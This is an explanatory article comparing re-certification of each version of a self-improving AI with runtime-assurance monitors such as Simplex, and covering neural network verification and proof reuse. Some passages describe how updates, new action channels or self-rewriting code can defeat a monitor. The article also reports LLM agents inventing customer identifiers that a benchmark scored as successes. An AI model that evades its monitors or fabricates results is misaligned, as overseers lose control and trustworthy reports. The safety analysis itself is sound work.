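# Re-certifying every version of a self-improving AI system, compared with runtime assurance

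## What re-certification and runtime assurance each promise

Re-certification and runtime assurance are two ways to keep an AI system safe as it changes. Under re-certification, engineers establish the safety claim again for each new version, by proof or testing, before letting it act. Under runtime assurance, they treat the changing part as untrusted. A monitor checks the system as it runs and switches to a simpler, trusted fallback behaviour when a safety condition is about to fail.

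A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a proof about a network applies only to one set of weights. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the network as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ a vector of constants. The verifier has to show that the output meets some condition for every $x$ in a chosen region. Changing $\theta$ produces a different function, so the earlier proof is still correct for the old network but doesn't cover the new one.

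Self-improving systems change their weights often, and some also change their code and tools. If verification became good and fast enough to keep up with these changes, engineers might be able to do without the runtime monitor.

### What changes when a system improves itself

Self-improvement here means any lasting change to a system that results from its own operation or output: retraining on new data, fine-tuning, edits to its own code, or a successor model that it helps to produce. *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robot learning by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), sorts the parts that can change into three groups: the weights of the learned models; the harness, meaning everything around the models, such as prompts, memory, stored skills and controller code; and the improvement procedure that produces and selects the changes. The survey's definition of self-improvement is narrower,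 counting only changes that the system makes and keeps without a human writing them in. The broader definition is more useful for a safety claim because a proof about a system no longer applies after retraining, whoever started it.

All of these kinds exist in some form. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a method that updates a robot's controller from its experience in deployment and from human corrections, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and executable tests evaluate each candidate. It also covers RoboCat, which comes close to a successor model because a version that has adapted to a new task generates training data for the next general version. Engineers also make more routine updates when they prune networks, store their weights at lower precision to save computing time, or correct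 their behavior on inputs they handled wrongly.

There is less evidence for the stronger idea of a robot whose method of improving itself also gets better from round to round, and neither survey found a demonstration. That hardly matters here, because even a fixed method that produces new weights every week produces weights that last week's proof doesn't cover.

*Argus* (2026) describes an agent system that revises its memory, skills and procedures while the model's weights stay fixed. A proof about the model would remain valid after every such update, but it would not certify the whole system, which might behave differently because the harness controls which inputs reach the model and what happens to its outputs. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask that evidence for release cover the complete combination of components under the intended conditions.

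The running example in this section is a delivery van driven by a neural network. The network takes in the van's speed and the distances to nearby objects, and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. The operator retrains it every week on the latest driving data, so every Monday there is a new set of weights to deploy.

### The two promises

For the van, re-certification means a claim of the form "version $k$ satisfies property $P$ over domain $D$". The operating domain $D$ is the set of inputs and conditions for which the claim holds, say all speeds up to 50 km/h and all obstacle distances under 10 metres. Property $P$ might be that the network brakes. In symbols:

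$$\text{for every } x \in D:\quad f(x;\theta_k) \text{ satisfies } P.$$

The subscript $k$ is where the labour comes in. Week 13 needs its own claim, however good the one for week 12 was.

A certificate is a checkable proof of such a claim. *BlockCert* (2025) takes as its model proof-carrying code, in which a producer ships a program with a proof that the program meets a safety policy, and the host checks the proof before running the program. The host does not have to trust the producer, which is useful when the producer is a self-improving system.

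A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a new version, and some gates do not require a proof. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), each new capability of an agent system must pass an acceptance suite that the developers declared beforehand, and the developers recheck the system's standing guarantees at each release. When such a suite runs test cases, it produces test evidence, which covers only the cases run.

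*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats agents as programs and proves that, when their behaviour is unbounded and proposals may refer to themselves, no gate that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and accept every real improvement. Bounding the evaluation and the number of proposals makes a correct gate possible, but it is correct only about the bounded score it measures. The paper also shows that accepted updates can raise that score in every round while the true score falls. The impossibility result therefore does not rule out certificates for a stated property, but it makes the choice of property very important.

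Runtime assurance comes with a claim of a different shape: whatever the component proposes, the system stays in the safe set. In the scheme that Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out, the untrusted controller produces a desired command. A separate mechanism takes that command together with the current state of the vehicle and issues the actual command, which it keeps as close to the desired one as safety permits. (In the best-known variant, the Simplex design, it simply switches to a backup controller.)

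"Safe" has a precise meaning in this setting. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so it violates no constraint yet, but it can no longer stop. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that obey the constraints now from the smaller safe set $C_S$, the states from which the available control can go on obeying them. If $s(t)$ is the state of the van at time $t$, the claim is:

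$$\text{for every primary controller}:\quad s(t_0)\in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; s(t)\in C_S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0.$$

The promise of runtime assurance is not tied to a particular version of the system. Hobbs and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller, and they cite the wish to update complex software quickly as one reason the method is popular.

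Re-certification covers a range of inputs to one fixed controller, while runtime assurance covers a range of controllers as long as the monitor, the fallback and the model of how the vehicle moves stay fixed. If brake wear makes that model wrong, the runtime guarantee no longer holds. The Monday update doesn't affect a monitor that uses radar distance and wheel speed, but it does affect one that reads the driving network's internal features. Zhou and colleagues point out that detectors of this second kind need to be recalibrated after the network changes.

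Specialists also disagree about how much work runtime assurance saves. ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for aircraft, supports using it around functions that have not gone through the usual development checks. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, written for NASA, recommend that the untrusted function keep all its assurance obligations, because safety depends on the integrated system and its two parts may interact in hazardous ways. Hobbs and colleagues take a position in between, treating runtime assurance as an addition to some level of confidence in the primary controller. None of these positions allows the van's operator to install any network at all and rely on the monitor to handle its failures.

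### How a verifier checks a network

A verifier checks a whole region of inputs at once, rather than one input at a time as testing does, so a proof can cover infinitely many cases. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes each property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. One of his examples requires that a robot's control network not choose "right" in any state with an obstacle to the robot's right.

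The simplest method computes the range of possible values layer by layer through the network. Suppose one input lies between 0 and 1, another lies between 2 and 3, and a unit computes twice the first plus the second. Its result must lie between 2 and 5. The result then goes through an activation function, usually a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Every value in this range is positive, so the output also lies between 2 and 5. This short calculation proves that the output never exceeds 5 for any input in the region.

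These bounds are safe but often too wide. Take a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The true output is never negative. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 1 for the ReLU and −1 to 1 for $-x$, hence −1 to 2 for the sum, so the verifier cannot rule out a negative output. Albarghouthi explains that this happens because intervals don't record how values relate to one another, in this case that both terms come from the same $x$. More elaborate shapes lose less of this information but require more computation.

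Branch and bound deals with what is left over. The verifier splits the question on a ReLU, one case for each of its two phases:

- If $x \ge 0$, the ReLU passes $x$ through, and the output is $x - x = 0$.
- If $x < 0$, the ReLU gives 0, and the output is $-x$, which is positive.

Neither case allows a negative output, so the property holds. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, a network is linear and easy to check. But $N$ ReLUs allow up to $2^N$ combinations, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Verifiers therefore split a ReLU into its two cases only where the bounds are too loose. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) works through a network with four ReLUs and a quantity that must not fall below zero. The first lower bound is −7, which neither proves nor disproves the property. Four splits complete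 the proof, with five final cases to check instead of a possible sixteen.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Re-certification requires a sound verifier, because an unsound one could certify an unsafe network for use on the road. Incompleteness is more tolerable, although an incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" about a true property, and the operator then sometimes has to reject a good network. Ugare and colleagues observe that incomplete methods can handle larger networks than complete ones.

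The field's annual competition reflects this order of priorities. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe tasks that each consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

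### What it would take to replace the monitor

The van's operator could remove the monitor and rely on weekly certificates only if the certificates met requirements for coverage, timing and validity in the conditions the van faces.

Coverage means that the certificate rules out every hazard that the monitor guarded against. A monitor that keeps the van a stopping distance away from obstacles responds to the physical situation, whether the danger came from bad weights, a bug in the route planner or an odd street layout. A certificate for the network covers only the property that someone wrote down for the network. Albarghouthi discusses a well-known neural collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for which researchers verified several such properties. One required the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 when an intruder was distant and slow. He concedes that these properties do not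 account for all scenarios, and he is among those who think specification is harder than verification. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only once engineers have connected it to the requirements of the whole system. Someone had to write down the monitor's constraints too, and the monitor does nothing about a hazard that nobody thought of. The certificates therefore have to cover the monitor's list of hazards, which is a weaker requirement than covering all hazards.

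The certificate must arrive before the new version acts. Ugare and colleagues stress that standard complete verifiers start from scratch after even a slight change to the weights, and they try to reuse the old proof instead. The operator of the van has at most a week. A late certificate isn't necessarily dangerous, because the van can keep running last week's network and lose only the improvement. But the delay may be dangerous if the retraining was meant to fix a fault, or if the roads have changed and last week's certificate no longer fits them.

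A certificate applies only within its domain of operating conditions, which can be small. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), the domain for a controller is a finite list of start and target positions. The computer on board can also differ from the one assumed in the proof. Verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers, so their results depend on precision and the order of operations. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks whose behaviour changes with the machine they run on, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour correctly. Because these networks were deliberately sabotaged, the result is little evidence of how often ordinary rounding would matter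 to a van. It does show that a sound proof about a network in exact arithmetic can be false of the deployed network.

Runtime assurance carries the same risk. Brat and Pai want engineers to verify that the domain they assumed for the monitor and the fallback matches the real one, and Zhou and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbances. But the requirement matters more for anyone who hopes to remove the monitor. Zhou and colleagues want the assessed conditions to stay explicit after an update so that runtime monitoring can detect when they no longer hold. If the van's certificate covers only dry roads, the van needs a way to detect rain and a safe way to respond.

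## How runtime assurance works, what it costs and what it assumes

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the best-known design for runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that operators could replace control software while the equipment was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve the yield and quality of a factory process. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left the company, and the last attempt to modify that code had brought the whole process down.

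Running several copies of the software, a standard protection against computer failure, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose three computers vote on every output. If engineers upgrade one of them, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, its faulty output wins the vote. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. In their design, the computers check whether the plant stays within its limits, so a new controller can act differently from the old one without being outvoted.

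Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, and the researchers report that control could improve but not degrade. To upgrade, the system first ran the new controller beside the old one on live data, monitoring the new one's output without using it, and switched over only after that output had settled.

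Other papers from the 1990s have the same purpose. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1996) covers bought-in components, whose vendors force customers to upgrade and whose new releases inevitably contain some bugs. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

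Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* turned the design into a general principle. His later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives a simple example. An engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the items only through a verified routine, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any of them. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that even a human could do the fast sorting.

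A sorted list is easy to check before anyone uses it, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command has taken effect, which is easier to determine.

### The parts and the switching rule

In a Simplex design for the delivery van, the driving network is the *advanced controller*, the untrusted component. The *baseline controller* is the fallback, which brakes at full force in a straight line. The *decision module* is the monitor that chooses between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*). The baseline controller can be an older one that already works, as in Kloos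 and Majumdar's *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*.

The decision module relies on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the van safe from then on. A fallback that can only brake has a smaller recoverable region than one that can also swerve. The region may therefore be smaller than the safe set $C_S$ of Hobbs and colleagues, which allows for any control available to the vehicle.

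Because the module makes its choice at intervals, it has to look ahead to the next one. Phan and colleagues state the test for systems with several pairs of controllers. For a single pair with a decision period $T$, the advanced controller may stay in charge if two conditions hold:

- every state that the van could reach within time $T$ is safe;
- every state that it could be in at exactly time $T$ lies in the recoverable region.

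If either condition fails, the fallback takes over. This check doesn't depend on any assumptions about the advanced controller, so "could reach" covers every state the vehicle can physically get to. Some designs later return control to the advanced controller once the conditions hold again.

### A worked example

Suppose the van is moving at $v = 10$ m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it at $b = 5$ m/s², and the decision module acts every $T = 0.1$ s. In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as the engine allows until the next decision, say at $a = 2$ m/s².

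In that tenth of a second the van covers

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 = 1.0 + 0.01 = 1.01 \text{ m}$$

and reaches 10.2 m/s. From that speed it needs

$$\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} = \frac{10.2^2}{10} \approx 10.40 \text{ m}$$

to stop. The sum is about 11.4 m, so the fallback must take over when the gap falls below that distance. If the monitor waited for one more decision, a full-throttle command in between could make a collision unavoidable.

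The calculation does not use the network's weights. The 2 m/s² is a property of the engine, so 11.4 m is as valid for the week 13 network as for the week 12 network, and would be valid for a network with random weights.

This independence reduces performance somewhat. A network that held its speed would need only 11.0 m. One that was already braking gently, at 3 m/s², would need about 10.4 m, so the monitor would interrupt it a metre too early. Engineers can recover part of the lost performance if the decision module also examines the network's actual command. In Sha's version, the module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others.

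### What a monitor can enforce

Some requirements cannot be enforced by any monitor of this general kind. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is one whose violation happens at a definite point in a single run and cannot be undone.

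"The van never hits an obstacle" is a safety property, but "every parcel eventually arrives" is not, because a parcel might still arrive no matter how late it is. A ban on leaking secrets is not always a safety property either. Checking whether a program's output reveals a secret can require comparing it with what the program would have produced if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that takes place. Proofs made in advance don't have this limit in principle, since they can cover all possible runs together.

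Schneider's result shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it may still be unable to enforce a particular one. To do so, it has to observe the relevant step and be able to prevent it. With ordinary software, terminating the program is usually enough. Cutting off the driving network does not stop a moving van, so a Simplex monitor needs a recoverable region as well as a rule.

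Adding a deadline to a requirement that a task eventually be completed lets a monitor check it, but enforcing the deadline requires a fallback that can complete the task on time. Phan and colleagues study such a requirement for a small ground rover that must visit all its destinations within a set time. They note that Simplex has not traditionally handled such requirements.

### The case for removing the monitor

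Under runtime assurance, the network remains untrusted however well it drives, and the operator pays for the monitor and the fallback as long as the van is in service. If engineers could certify each new network to the same standard, the monitor and fallback would seem a redundant expense. Sha and colleagues, who designed Simplex, wrote that engineers can reduce some of the protective measures around a component when its risk decreases, but they gave no threshold for deciding when the risk has fallen far enough.

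The fallback may also be hard to build. Brat and Pai recommend that engineers verify that it is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it. This is manageable for a van that brakes on a dry road but much harder for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. When the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, engineers can derive a fallback and a switching rule by solving a standard matrix problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. An operator who turned to runtime assurance because the network was too hard to verify might then face a similar problem with the fallback.

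A simple fallback also restricts what the advanced controller may do. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. Any ability the normal controller has outside that range goes unused. The same would happen to a self-improving driver whose fallback never improves, and more ability would go unused with each version that could have driven safely closer to the limit.

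Switching controllers can itself create hazards. Phan and colleagues describe a rover whose mission planner, when the battery runs low, falls back to a plan of returning to the last power station. The plan works only if the navigation system gets there within an energy budget. The navigation system's fallback controller keeps to that budget, but its advanced controller does not. If only the mission planner switches, the rover may run out of power on the way back, even though each monitor has worked correctly. The two systems must therefore switch together. In a system with $n$ pairs of advanced and fallback controllers, a central monitor might have to consider $2^n$ combinations. Phan and colleagues avoid this by giving each component a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. For similar reasons, Brat and Pai ask engineers to identify the hazards that the monitor adds. For example,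 a false alarm could make a van brake hard with a lorry close behind it.

Despite these costs, runtime assurance is already in use. Brat and Pai cite a ground-collision avoidance system on military aircraft, in which the untrusted component is the pilot, a human who can't be certified. The system warns the pilot of an imminent impact and, if the pilot doesn't respond, takes control and flies the aircraft clear.

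### Agents with no safe place to stop

The objection about fallbacks is most serious for software agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. Suppose an agent has cancelled a customer's flight and is about to book the replacement when the monitor detects a breach of the rules. Stopping the agent would leave the customer without a seat, but letting it continue would allow the breach. It may be impossible to undo the cancellation because someone else has taken the original seat.

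Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how a runtime check affects agents on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with written company policies. Two small open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted every task three times in each of three set-ups, for 2,970 runs in total.

In the basic set-up, the model's actions took effect immediately. In another, the same model planned each step and checked each action against general rules before execution. The most heavily guarded set-up added the company's policy to the checking prompt, including the requirement to confirm a customer's identity before changing a booking. When the check rejected an action, the model received an explanation and could revise it, with up to three attempts.

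For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the check intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant actions, but the agent completed the task and obeyed every rule in hardly any runs. The guarded agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Sah and colleagues call the extra length and computation the verifier tax. The table compares the basic set-up with one that included the company's policy.

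| Model and tasks | Completed, no check | Completed, policy check | Completed safely, no check | Completed safely, policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

These figures show that monitoring takes extra computing, but they are weak evidence that it prevents agents from finishing their work safely. The agents almost never finished safely without the check either, and GLM-4-9B did somewhat better with it on the airline tasks. A rejection by itself also did little damage, and the models failed most of the tasks with or without one. Among the guarded runs, those with a rejection but no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs that had neither.

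The interception rate of 94% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. An audit found invented or ungrounded identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs across the three set-ups. In one run without a check, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated database accepted the guess, and the run counted as a success. The auditors looked for such cases with a strict script, whereas the runtime check was the same language model reading text. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that textual checks cannot easily establish where an identifier came from. They suggest, but did not test, a program that rejects any identifier absent from earlier tool results.

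The agents in this experiment also had no baseline controller to fall back on, which a Simplex design depends on. After a rejection, the untrusted model had to find a safe alternative by itself, and if it failed three times, the system executed the model's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, so it explains little of the result. The lack of a fallback may be realistic for today's agents, since it is unclear what a trusted fallback for a half-finished booking would be. A human clerk could take over the conversation, but that would be slow.

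In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) consider the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their field, but they stress that it rests on this single study and needs replication. They also judge runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on such agents. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. However, its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences, whereas the customer in the airline example needs the whole transaction to be correct.

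### A fallback that needs no proof in advance

Mehmood and colleagues answer the objection that someone must first verify the fallback. In their Black-Box Simplex design both controllers may be unverified, and even wrong, because the decision module checks the fallback's plan each time before relying on it. For the van, one round would go as follows:

1. The driving network proposes its next command.
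2. An unverified planner extends that command into a complete plan, for instance to pull over and park.
3. The decision module simulates the plan on a model of the vehicle. If the measurements or the motion are uncertain, it computes all the states that could result.
4. If the plan is safe throughout and ends in a state that is safe to hold for ever, the module stores it and executes the first command.
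5. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries on with the plan it stored before.

The safety theorem assumes that the system starts with a permanently safe plan and that the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. Under these assumptions, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce. The proof is by induction. At each step, the stored plan is safe from the current state. After the system executes the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is still safe, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan.

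A decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem, but the van would never leave the depot. Mehmood and colleagues also prove a companion result about performance. If the advanced controller's commands always leave some safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan, and the decision module always accepts it, then the advanced controller stays in control at every step. This partly answers the complaint about lost performance, because the monitor should intervene less often as a network gets better at leaving safe plans available.

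In their first case study, simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without colliding. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by stopping their calculations early. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots still reached their targets. They stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot scenario, the check took about 2 milliseconds even with disturbances at every step.

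The second study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft. The fallback was a set of neural networks from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system also used in Albarghouthi's verification example. Researchers have proved properties of such networks in isolation, but Mehmood and colleagues observe that those proofs do not imply that aircraft using the networks will avoid collisions. When three aircraft used the networks directly, two came within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near miss. This was a harsh test, because the system was designed for two aircraft. With Black-Box Simplex required to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, the closest any two came was 1,602 feet.

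Both designs kept four aircraft safe, but the original networks kept them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and so disturbed their routes much less. Runtime checking can therefore be less conservative than the fallback it checks. With fifteen aircraft, the networks caused a collision when used alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

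The half-foot margin is meaningful only in a simulation whose model is exactly right. Computing time may also be a problem, because the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor handled fifteen aircraft in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. A check that ran out of time would not endanger the aircraft, since they would continue on the stored plan, but they would spend more time on their backup plans.

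Black-Box Simplex thus doesn't require the fallback to be proved safe in advance, but it relies more on the decision module and its model of the vehicle. Mehmood and colleagues consider it reasonable to require an accurate model, because conventional control theory requires one too. However, the model is difficult to keep accurate when the system changes itself.

### Updates that invalidate the monitor

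Suppose the retrained network drives so well that the operator lets the van tow a trailer. With the extra weight, the brakes slow the van by only 4 m/s². The calculation becomes

$$1.01 + \frac{10.2^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 14.0 \text{ m}.$$

The monitor still triggers the fallback only when the gap falls below 11.4 m. In the worst case, the fallback starts to brake 10.4 m from the obstacle at 10.2 m/s, but the van needs 13.0 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s (16 km/h). The monitor and the fallback both work as proved, but the proofs assumed a van without a trailer.

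Black-Box Simplex would fail in the same way if it kept simulating the lighter vehicle. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, explains that a physical failure can also change a system's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works, and proposes a more robust version.

The operator could assume the weaker braking from the start. Every van, including those without a trailer, would then switch at 14.0 m and lose 2.6 m of useful distance. Or the monitor could estimate the braking force from recent stops and adjust the threshold. That would avoid the loss but make the monitor more complicated, and Brat and Pai recommend that runtime assurance be simpler than the system it protects.

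A monitor also has to control every route by which the untrusted component can affect the world. In the 1995 design, the trusted safety unit carried all communication between the untrusted software and anything outside its module. Sha and colleagues call this a necessary condition for keeping that software in a safe state. The van's monitor covers steering, throttle and brakes. If an update lets the network unlock the trailer coupling or send route instructions to other vans, the proof about stopping distances does not cover those actions. This problem arises more easily with software agents, since giving one a new tool may take only a few lines of code.

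Finally, the monitored component must not be able to interfere with the monitor. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component always runs on time. An update can violate the timing requirement by accident. For example, if a larger driving network shares a processor with the monitor and slows the monitor's decisions from every 0.1 s to every 0.2 s, the correct threshold rises to about 12.9 m, even though the engine, the brakes and the monitor's code have not changed. Mehmood and colleagues mention separate hardware for the untrusted controllers as extra protection.

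Corruption of the monitor is a greater danger when a system can rewrite its own code, because that code may include the monitor. The early Simplex prototypes partly addressed this threat. With three computers, the system could withstand even malicious software with full administrative access, as long as the software was confined to one computer. That guarantee would not cover a self-improving system with access to all three.

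Runtime assurance is therefore independent of the version only when updates change just the weights, and only while the vehicle's dynamics, its action channels and the monitor's isolation stay as the engineers modelled them. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for machines that use large pretrained models, and they want engineers to number the versions of the contracts between components and revise them along with the model, its training data and its operating domain. An ordinary Monday retraining of the van would leave the monitor's proof valid, but if the van gained a trailer, a new actuator or a shared processor, engineers would have to verify the monitor again before it drove. That is also re-certification, though of a much smaller component than the driving network.

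## Reusing the old proof when a network is updated

The proof for the van's monitor can remain valid after an ordinary Monday retraining, but the proof for the driving network cannot. The tiny network in the earlier example computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x$, which is never negative for $x$ between −1 and 1. If retraining changes one weight by one per cent, so that the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1.01x$, the output at $x=1$ is −0.01 and the property is false. A change of the same size in the other direction gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.99x$, which still satisfies the property. The old proof used the exact original weight, so it does not establish whether either updated network satisfies the property.

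An update therefore voids the certificate even when the property still holds, and someone has to verify the new network. Verifying one property of a small network may take seconds, but engineers usually need to verify many. Singh (2022), in *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification*, estimates that experts write roughly 10,000 to 100,000 specifications for one safety-critical network. At a minute each, 10,000 specifications would occupy one machine for almost seven days, which is all the time the van's operator has. Ugare and colleagues report that, because verification takes so long, developers still judge updated networks mainly by test-set accuracy.

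Ordinary software had a similar problem, and tools that recheck only the edited part of a program now work at industrial scale. They save work because a programmer's edit usually changes a small part of a large program. Retraining a network typically changes weights in many layers at once, so there may be no unchanged part to skip. However, the network keeps its structure, and the old and new versions behave alike on most inputs.

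The old proof for the tiny network treated $x \ge 0$ and $x < 0$ as separate cases, and the verifier can reuse that split for the updated versions. The same two cases are enough to prove the property for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.99x$, and for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1.01x$ the case $x \ge 0$ contains the counterexample. The verifier still has to redo the arithmetic.

### How IVAN reuses a proof

Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN on this idea. It works with verifiers that use branch and bound, and it starts from a record of the old proof called a specification tree. The root is the whole verification problem. Wherever the verifier split a ReLU, the tree has two branches, one for each phase. The leaves are the cases that the verifier settled.

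The paper's worked example is the network with four ReLUs and a first lower bound of −7. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output plus 14 never falls below zero. The verifier makes one bounding call for each node of the tree to compute a lower bound. The proof for the original network took nine calls, one for the root and two for each of the four splits. Five of those calls settled a leaf, while the other four gave bounds too loose to settle the node and led to a split.

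An update then changes the weights. A verifier that starts from scratch builds the same tree again, with nine calls and four splits. IVAN's simplest shortcut is to start at the five old leaves and skip the four inner nodes, where the bounds failed last time and would probably fail again. In the example, the bounds succeed at all five leaves, so the new proof takes five calls and no splits.

Starting at the leaves is safe because together they cover every possible input, whatever the weights are. If the bounds for one leaf are too loose for the new network, IVAN splits that leaf further. Ugare and colleagues prove that the method stays sound and complete.

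However, when both networks need the same tree, plain reuse cuts the number of calls by a factor of less than two. A tree with $m$ leaves has $2m-1$ nodes, so the factor is $(2m-1)/m$. To save more, the verifier needs a smaller tree.

IVAN gets a smaller tree by learning which splits were worthwhile. A branch-and-bound verifier has to guess which ReLU to split next, and its guesses are often poor. Once the old proof is complete, IVAN can look up how far each split raised the lower bound. It takes the smaller of the improvements in the two branches and averages this over all the places where the verifier split that ReLU. The result, $H_{\text{obs}}$, then adjusts the verifier's usual estimate $H$:

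$$H_\Delta = \alpha H + (1-\alpha)(H_{\text{obs}} - \theta).$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the usual estimate keeps. The threshold $\theta$ is the improvement below which a split counts against its ReLU. Without this penalty ($\theta = 0$), reordering alone gave no speedup on one of the networks tested.

In the example, the original verifier split the ReLU $r_1$ first, but this helped very little. The new ranking puts $r_1$ last. A verifier that starts from scratch with this ranking needs five calls and two splits.

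Reusing the old tree makes it hard to reorder the splits, because the tree already contains them in their old order. IVAN therefore prunes the tree. It deletes the poor split on $r_1$ at the root, which leaves two subtrees, only one of which can take the root's place. It keeps the subtree whose top node had a bound closer to the root's, since the splits there are more likely to suit the undivided question, and discards the other. The pruned tree has three leaves, and all three succeed for the updated network, so the complete method needs three calls instead of the nine it needs when starting fresh.

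### How much time it saves

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 neurons. Some recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and others recognise objects in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They checked whether each classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel of a given image varies by a small amount. They also tested IVAN on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. They updated the networks by rounding the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers.

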